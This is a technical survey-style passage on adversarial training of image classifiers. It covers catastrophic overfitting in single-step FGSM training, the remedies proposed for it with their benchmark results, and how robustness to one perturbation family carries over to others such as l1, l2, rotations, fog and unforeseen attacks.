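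A network can resist its training attack through gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. In an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, adversarial training weakened the attack as well as the network's response to it. Attack images built with the adversarially trained network fooled an undefended network of another design 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images built with an ordinary network.

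### How the loss surface bends

A one-dimensional example shows how FGSM's straight-line approximation can fail. Let $t$ be the fraction of the budget that an attacker spends in the FGSM direction, and let $m(t)$ be the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, so that the network is right when $m$ is positive. Suppose

$$m(t) = 2 - 12\,t\,(1 - t)$$

At the original image, the lead is 2 and its slope is −12. A straight line with that slope predicts a lead of −10 at $t = 1$, so FGSM takes the full step to that point. The true lead there is 2, the same as at the start. Halfway there, the lead is −1 and the network misclassifies the image. A PGD attack with steps a quarter as long reduces the lead to −0.25 after one step and −1 after two.

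The outer step of training then receives an example that the network already classifies well, so the loss doesn't include the mistake halfway along the FGSM step. Training weakens the attack only as a side effect, because a bent loss surface lowers the loss at the points FGSM returns as well as a flat one does. From then on, FGSM examples no longer show whether the network is robust.

Wong and colleagues, who coined the term catastrophic overfitting for this collapse, found signs of the bend in trained networks. Successful PGD attacks tended to move pixels by close to the full budget in a robust network, but by intermediate amounts after the collapse, as in the example.

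Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured the bending directly. They compared the loss gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ in its family:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right]$$

This gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the family and 0 if the two gradients are typically perpendicular. For about the first 22 epochs of an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

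Training starts well because the loss is nearly linear at random initial weights. Gradient alignment was 0.85 in the untrained network, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that it is at least 0.5 for very wide single-layer convolutional networks at initialisation. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the same sequence, with FGSM about as effective as PGD early in training and the loss surface sharply curved later.

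Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a single-layer convolutional network with four filters, where they could trace the cause. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. On an unaltered image, its output was mostly just below zero, so the ReLU units after it were off. A little noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the direction of the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks, so the explanation for those networks rests on the similar pattern of collapse.

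Researchers have also studied which patterns the network relies on after the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a hidden trigger. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused the collapse by adding features to the training images.

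### What happens to the weights

The collapse takes less than an epoch, so measurements made once per epoch show little of how it happens. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Each checkpoint held the current weights and a running average of past weights. After every batch, the new average was 99.95% the old average and 0.05% the current weights.

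Accuracy under PGD-10, a ten-step attack, fell from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next. Part of this fall happened between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, where PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM now pushed images at right angles to an effective attack. Networks using the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

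The rise in ordinary accuracy fits the mechanism, because training against a harmless attack amounts to training on nearly unaltered images. There was also some warning of the collapse, since checkpoints 50 batches apart showed the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. Testing with a weaker multi-step attack did not reveal the collapse at all, as accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

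The order in which images failed was partly predictable. About 16% of the initially robust validation images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these already had smaller leads for the correct label. The order of failure also had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the order in a second, independently trained network.

Pan then asked why training does not repair the damage. For 12 checkpoints around the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the current weights $w$:

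$$w(s) = \bar{w} + s\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Pan recomputed the FGSM attack at each point and measured the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ and the PGD-10 accuracy $R$. The objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD-10 accuracy, mostly in the last part of the path.

Pan calls a direction $v$ in weight space "blind" if moving along it hardly changes the objective but destroys robustness:

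$$|\mathcal{L}(w + sv) - \mathcal{L}(w)| \le a s, \qquad |R(w + sv) - R(w)| \ge b s, \qquad b \gg a$$

Both changes are relative to the quantity's own level. In the experiment, $b$ was about ten times $a$.

The average gradient step along $v$ is $-\eta \, \nabla\mathcal{L} \cdot v$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Its magnitude is at most about $\eta a$, so when $a$ is small, random variation between batches can move the weights along $v$, and training does almost nothing to move them back. The unused weights in the earlier linear example were an extreme case, because their gradient was exactly zero.

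The measurements show that robustness can vanish with little change in the training objective, but the change may be larger than it looks. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each target over the wrong classes. With ten classes and the usual form of smoothing, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, and guessing uniformly gives 2.30. If the measured objective includes this smoothing, 7.5% of a loss of 1.8 is about a sixth of that range. Accuracy under FGSM also doubled during the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, which suggests that the objective improved noticeably in their run.

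The argument about forces also explains why the weights stay in the collapsed region better than it explains how they got there. Pan attributes the move to unbiased random drift, which averaging should cancel. But Pan made these measurements in plain FGSM training, where it also reports that the drift has a persistent bias that eventually moves the average too. Something other than noise was therefore probably pushing the weights. Averaging also doesn't remove a random walk, because the mean of all its positions still has about a third of the variance of the latest one.

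The average may have stayed robust at first simply because it lags. After 100 batches, the new weights make up only about 5% of it. Longer records give mixed evidence. In a public benchmark, 11 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The average also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs later, but never did in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

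### Random starts and shorter steps

One way to keep training from weakening its own attack is to take the attack images from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues added images built to fool fixed, pretrained networks. The highest error rate under any attack transferred from a new network fell from 40.8% to 34.0%. Multi-step attacks on the trained network itself still succeeded, because images built to fool other networks only approximate the ones that would fool it most.

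Wong and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They start FGSM from a random allowed perturbation, take a step of 10/255 and clip the result to the 8/255 limit. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 46.06%, and training took 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already reported that random starts prevent label leaking and gradient masking.

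Researchers disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues proposed that they add variety, because plain FGSM always changes every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every pixel change to the full budget at the end. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training did not require smaller changes.

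They argued instead that random starts shorten the perturbation, and that a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. After clipping, the average $\ell_2$ length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When they stopped each run at its best point, plain FGSM with a 7/255 step reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. A full 8/255 step reached 36.35%.

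On this account, random starts only raise the perturbation budget at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM with random starts up to 9/255. At 10/255, even training with random starts gave zero accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet at 6/255, the run with random starts collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1% accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%, though each method was run only once.

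The explanation based on length is hard to reconcile with N-FGSM, a noise-based method from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022). N-FGSM adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not clip the result. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, the perturbation is about 1.7 times as long as with ordinary random starts. By that explanation, the extra length should make collapse more likely, but N-FGSM trained successfully at budgets where random starts failed. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface, and their plots of the trained networks show no sign of the usual distortion.

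N-FGSM also trains on inputs outside the family it is meant to protect. It adds noise of up to twice the budget and does not clip the perturbation, so about half the pixels in each example move by more than $\epsilon$. This constrains the network at some inputs outside the family, but only close to the data.

### Straighter gradients and more steps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, enforces the assumption behind FGSM. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

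$$\lambda \; \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right]$$

The penalty is zero if the gradient points the same way at $x$ and $x + \eta$. It constrains only the gradient's direction, so the loss may still rise steeply. When the directions match, though, FGSM can find the rise and training can reduce it. Training with the penalty takes about three times as much compute as plain FGSM training, because the optimiser has to differentiate a gradient.

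Multi-step training allows the loss surface to curve but recomputes the gradient at each step. In the one-dimensional example, PGD stops at the midpoint, so the loss includes the network's mistake. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results on CIFAR-10 show that this protection depends on the number of steps. They trained and tested each network at the same perturbation budget, without early stopping, and averaged the results over five seeds. "Free" training uses the same gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights.

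| Training method | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random starts | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| "Free" training | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, all the remedies look similar. At 16/255, two of them fail completely and two-step PGD fails in some runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds. GradAlign prevents the collapse even at 32/255, but the network then classifies only about 23% of unaltered images correctly. GradAlign's score at 16/255 also falls from 28.88% to 20.56% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

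Stopping training before the collapse takes less computation than any of these methods, but it reduces accuracy. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training early, the network kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14%, compared with 85.18% without early stopping.

### Resetting the weights, and current scores

Pan's remedy acts on the weights. After each epoch, a guard measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the weights with their running average. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in healthy runs, but it fell at least 9.6 points below in the first bad epoch of every collapse. With a threshold of ten points, the guard reset one run an epoch later, to an average that had already deteriorated, and the run finished with 7.94% accuracy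 under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

A reset helps only if the average is still robust. In plain FGSM training the average loses robustness too, and the guard reached only 38.34%. Pan therefore combined the guard with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty methods with the same network and training schedule. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for some of them and for Pan's method, which follows the same protocol. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds, or four for Pan's method.

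| Training method | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random starts | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 min |
| Pan's loss with the guard | 54.63% | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 63 min |
| PGD | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 116 min |
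| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |

LIET, a late response to the problem Kurakin and colleagues found, removes label information during training. Plain FGSM scores well above zero in the benchmark because the benchmark averages weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, which preserves much of the robustness a run had before it collapsed. Other methods adapt the attack's step size during training, according to the survey of remedies in *SORA* (2026).

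The best single-step methods now match PGD training on CIFAR-10 with roughly half the compute or less. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights. The guard was never triggered on that data set, so the gain came from the training loss.

Average scores can hide collapses in individual runs. ELLE, another method that encourages a locally straight loss, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, although the three runs differed only in their random seeds. Of four runs with Pan's loss and no guard, two scored above 50% and two scored about 7.5%. D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification predicts such variation.

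The variation also makes the guard difficult to evaluate. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but the guard acted in only one of them. One of the two seeds that had collapsed without the guard survived with it, even though no reset occurred. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes which seeds collapse, because it alters the sequence of random numbers. Four runs without a collapse are also statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

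One of the unguarded runs failed in a way the guard would not have detected. Its PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed at 59.2% to the end of training, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions stayed at 0.85, but its accuracy on test images was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution, in which case no check on those images would have revealed the failure.

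## Does robustness to one family carry over to others?

A network can be robust to every perturbation in the family it was trained against and still fail against a different family. How much robustness carries over depends partly on which features the network uses, because a feature that is hard to change under one norm can be easy to change under another.

### A linear example

Suppose every positive example has one feature with value 1 and 100 features with value 0.1, and every negative example has the same values with the signs reversed. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on the large feature and 0 on the others. Classifier B puts a weight of 0 on the large feature and 0.1 on each small one. Both give a positive example a score of 1, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

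A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. As in the earlier linear models, an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget has a fixed total to spend, and does most damage by spending it all on the feature with the largest weight. Both cases follow from one rule:

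$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} |w \cdot \delta| = \epsilon \, \|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm $\|w\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. A perturbation that brings a score of 1 down to zero must have a size of at least $1/\|w\|_q$, which gives these radii:

| Classifier | $\ell_\infty$ radius | $\ell_2$ radius | $\ell_1$ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (large feature only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
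| B (small features only) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average of A and B | 0.18 | 1.41 | 2 |

Training against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.2 favours A, whose worst score is 0.8, over B, whose worst score is −1. Under $\ell_1$ perturbations of size 2, A's worst score is −1 and B's is 0.8, so $\ell_\infty$ training has selected the classifier that is less robust to $\ell_1$ perturbations. Training for $\ell_2$ favours the average of the two classifiers, which has a larger $\ell_1$ radius than A and a larger $\ell_\infty$ radius than B.

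With these two budgets, no classifier can resist both attackers. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can turn a positive example into the point with 1 in the large feature and −0.1 in all the small ones. The $\ell_1$ attacker can turn a negative example into the same point by changing only the large feature. Whatever label a classifier gives this point, it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

Here, robustness to one family forces the classifier to make a mistake on the other. The failure in the earlier example with 900 unused inputs had a different cause, since a classifier with smaller weights would have fitted the data just as well. On real data, one can distinguish the two causes by looking for a second network that is about as robust to the training family and also resists the new one.

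### A proof that two families can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved a version of this result for noisy data. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals the label with probability $p_0$ and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$. The sum of many weak features is good evidence about the label, even though each is poor evidence alone.

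The theorem gives the $\ell_\infty$ attacker a budget of $2\eta$ and the $\ell_1$ attacker a budget of 2. Every classifier then has an error rate of at least 50%, averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. In the proof, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts all the weak features until they have the distribution of the opposite class, and the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses the strong feature. A positive example after the first attack has the same distribution as a negative example after the second, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other, and its accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%.

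The argument extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to $\ell_2$, which is its own dual. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ noise combined with rotations and shifts, which they model as moving the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. The average error is then at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$. They point out that these distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorems do not determine how strongly the families conflict on images.

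### Three norms on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To measure the conflict, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against one norm at a time and against several together. For the combined training, they attacked each training image under every norm and trained on the perturbed version with the highest loss. They limited perturbations on MNIST to 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$, 10 in $\ell_1$ and 2 in $\ell_2$, and on CIFAR-10 to 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000/255 (about 7.8) in $\ell_1$. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images under the strongest of several attacks. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under attack in every norm tested.

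| Data set and training | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | All tested norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| MNIST, $\ell_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.0% |
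| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 71.0% | 16.4% | – | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 65.7% | 62.5% | – | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, robustness transferred much better from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ than from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_1$. The $\ell_1$-trained network had 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, even though an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation at this budget can have an $\ell_1$ length of 48, six times the length allowed in training. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network had only 16.4% accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks.

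The $\ell_\infty$-trained network's poor $\ell_1$ accuracy was mostly avoidable on the same data, since training on both norms raised $\ell_1$ accuracy by 46.1 points and lowered $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by only 5.3. The network did badly because its training loss did not penalize errors under $\ell_1$ attacks. Some conflict between the norms may remain. The combined network resisted both attacks on 61.1% of images, compared with the 66.2% that would be possible if protection against one did not reduce protection against the other.

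The conflict looks more severe on MNIST, where training on all three norms gave only 52.4%. Part of the reason is gradient masking. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network seemed to resist $\ell_2$ attacks, with 78.1% accuracy under PGD compared with 74.7% for the $\ell_2$-trained network. But its accuracy was only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's predicted labels and no gradients.

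Tramèr and Boneh traced this illusion to the network's first layer. Its strongest filters compute roughly $\max(0, \, x - 0.3)$ times a constant for each pixel value $x$, so they output zero until the pixel exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are background with value 0, where an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't activate the filters. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can raise four background pixels to 1, but the filters have zero gradient at 0, so PGD gets no information about which pixels to raise.

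The networks trained on all three norms learned similar filters. The $\ell_2$-trained network did not, although such filters would have lowered its training loss. It reached a solution with a higher loss that is more robust to strong $\ell_2$ attacks. This network's robustness therefore depended on optimisation as well as the objective.

### Rotations and mixed attacks

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison with the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used, trying every combination on a grid. The $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network kept about 0.2% accuracy on these, and the network trained on rotations and shifts kept almost none under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An ordinary network scored 0.0% against the rotations and shifts, so this test does not reproduce the earlier MNIST result, in which adversarial training seemed to make a network less robust to them.

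Training on both families again removed most of the failure. The resulting network was 89.6% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 85.6% accurate under rotations and shifts, compared with 91.4% and 94.6% for networks trained on each family alone. It withstood both kinds of attack on 83.8% of images.

An attacker can also combine the families. In what Tramèr and Boneh call an affine attack, the attacker uses a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1 - \beta$ of the other on the same image. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms this way is no stronger than the better of the two full attacks, because the drop in the score is a weighted average of the drops from each. Rotations don't simply add to the pixel values, and a rotation combined with noise can be a stronger attack than either alone.

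In the experiments, mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The two networks in this second test had been trained on both families, but never on an image that was both rotated and noisy.

### Attacks the designer did not foresee

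A real attacker may use neither norm-bounded perturbations nor rotations. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested networks against 32 attacks of five types on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Besides three norm-bounded types, they used elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly, and JPEG attacks, which alter the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format stores.

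Training against elastic attacks carried over poorly. When the warping budget was large, this training improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced accuracy against all other types. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks carried over better than training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It gave slightly lower accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy under all others. One possible reason is that $\ell_2$ training uses the large and small features together, as it did in the linear example.

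These comparisons depend on the budgets. A network can look robust against a new attack merely because the attack is weak, so Kang and colleagues tested each type over a wide range of sizes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built this idea into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. For an attack $A$, a network's score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

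The numerator sums the network's accuracy at six attack sizes. The denominator sums the best accuracy reached at each size by networks trained against $A$. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well against an unforeseen attack as if it had been trained against that attack. The benchmark averages this score over six attacks: $\ell_1$, elastic, JPEG, simulated fog, simulated snow and Gabor noise (a striped pattern). Budgets in the table below are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

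| Training on 100 ImageNet classes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

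Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but reduced the average score against other attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain the reduction, because the network trained with the larger $\ell_2$ budget was even less accurate on them and scored 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy $\ell_\infty$ training fits the network to $\ell_\infty$ attacks at the expense of other families.

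Even the network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 32 scored more than twice as high as an ordinary one, and $\ell_2$ training improved scores substantially against every attack except fog. This is strong evidence against the conjecture that adversarial training only moves weaknesses from one place to another. Adversarial training also carried over better than the tested alternatives that don't train on adversarial examples. The best of these, AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised the average score from an ordinary network's 13.2 to 23.2.

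In the 2023 version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the test with eight attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Among these, Wood overlays rings like those in timber, Glitch shifts colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons and Pixel makes the image blocky. The table gives accuracy for three networks that share the ResNet-50 design and for ConvNeXt-V2-large, a bigger and newer network pre-trained on more data without adversarial training.

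| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ | ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ | ConvNeXt-V2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 34.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% |
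| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% |
| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 19.2% |

Adversarial training improved ResNet-50's accuracy against all eight attacks, but the gains against Kaleidoscope and Gabor were tiny. ConvNeXt-V2-large did better on average, although it scored 0.0% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255. A network can therefore have some robustness to other attacks without being robust to small-norm perturbations. The comparison can't separate the effects of network size, design and data, and all the averages are low. The two approaches also seem to help against different attacks, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better against JPEG and Snow while ConvNeXt-V2-large did better against the other six.

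### Noise, fog and contrast

Much of the ordinary image damage that occurs without an attacker lies outside the training family. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) examines why adversarial training improves accuracy on noisy images and many kinds of blur but reduces it in fog and at low contrast. The paper quotes an earlier CIFAR-10 result in which accuracy on the most severe contrast change fell from 85.66% with ordinary training to 55.29% with adversarial training.

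Yin and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. Relative to the content of natural photographs, noise mostly disturbs the high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, and recorded the error rate. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

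A second test used filtered random noise scaled to a fixed size of 8. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise contained only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did much better on high-frequency noise.

A network trained with Gaussian noise instead of adversarial attacks showed the same pattern. This suggests that both methods lead networks to rely more on low-frequency information, and that the losses are a predictable side effect.

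Frequency doesn't fully explain which kinds of robustness carry over, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Matching the average strength of each wave evidently doesn't reproduce how the waves combine in fog. AutoAugment, which trains on varied image alterations chosen to improve accuracy on undamaged images, improved robustness to nearly every kind of damage tested.

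### Moving the starting image

The tests so far differ in the kind of perturbation. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) keeps the usual $\ell_\infty$ perturbation but changes the image it starts from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast of MNIST digits or added a grey background, checked that the network still classified the digits correctly, and then attacked the new images. Mądry and colleagues had trained the network with a budget of 0.3.

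The table gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last column, the attacker's limit is reduced in proportion to the contrast, so that the attack isn't stronger relative to the digit.

| Background and digit values | Accuracy before attack | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, reduced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (original) | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
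| 0.1 and 1 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.2 and 1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.3 and 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Every starting image is within 0.3 of its original, so it belongs to the training family and the network classifies it correctly, as it was trained to. The second change can take the image up to 0.6 from the original, twice the family's limit, though a person would still see the same digit. Adversarial training makes the network robust in a region around each training image, and that region doesn't shift when the image's brightness changes.

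Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "blind spots", regions that contain valid images but little training data. They measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images in the network's internal features, and attacks succeeded more often on distant images. This is only a correlation, and unusual images may be hard to classify for other reasons. On CIFAR-10, where images vary more, attacks succeeded on 37.9% of the unmodified test images that the network had classified correctly.

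The distance explanation fits the altered digits less well, because dimming them hardly changed the measured distances. The filters that Tramèr and Boneh found in the same network may be a better explanation. An attacker limited to 0.3 can't switch the filters on against a black background, but on a background of 0.3 every pixel is already at the threshold, so the slightest increase switches them on. On a background of 0.05, an attacker limited to 0.27 can raise pixels only 0.02 above the threshold and seldom succeeds. Raising the limit to 0.3 lets pixels pass the threshold by 0.05, and the attack then succeeds 75.20% of the time.

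If this is right, the network learned a rule that works only when the background is black, and the training family did not require a more general one. But thresholds may not be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a FashionMNIST network, where a lighter background and slightly lower contrast raised attack success from 6.40% to 62.60%. They also found it in networks with mathematical guarantees of robustness around their training images.

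### Pre-training and architecture

Most of these networks started from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studied adversarial training of pre-trained networks on small data sets. It covered 1,440 combinations of 40 pre-trained networks, two training losses, three ways of updating the weights and six data sets. Training always used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255. The tests used 23 perturbations: four attacks under each of the three norms and 11 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, snow and noise.

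The best results came from updating all the weights for 50 epochs. The top network was convolutional, with about 90 million parameters and ordinary pre-training on a large labelled data set. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six data sets and five test conditions. On two data sets, the best networks stayed above 80% in every condition, so a network can be robust to one small family and still perform well on several others.

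Adversarially pre-trained networks had an advantage only when the later training was limited to five epochs or to the final layer. With 50 epochs of full training, the best of them ranked ninth. This suggests that ordinary pre-training on varied data provides features that later adversarial training can make robust, which fits the results for large networks on the unforeseen attacks.

Training with the TRADES loss worked better overall than standard adversarial training. TRADES combines the ordinary loss on unaltered images with a penalty for changing the output when an attack alters the image. Its advantage grew with network size and was clearest in convolutional networks and in hybrids of convolution and attention, the mechanism behind transformers.

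The study also compared how networks ranked under different conditions. The average absolute correlation between conditions was 0.850 for large networks, 0.681 for medium ones and 0.611 for small ones. Because it uses absolute values, this measure would count a strong trade-off the same as strong agreement. The five conditions also include unaltered images and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the family used in training, so a network could rank well overall partly because of its ordinary accuracy and its resistance to familiar attacks.

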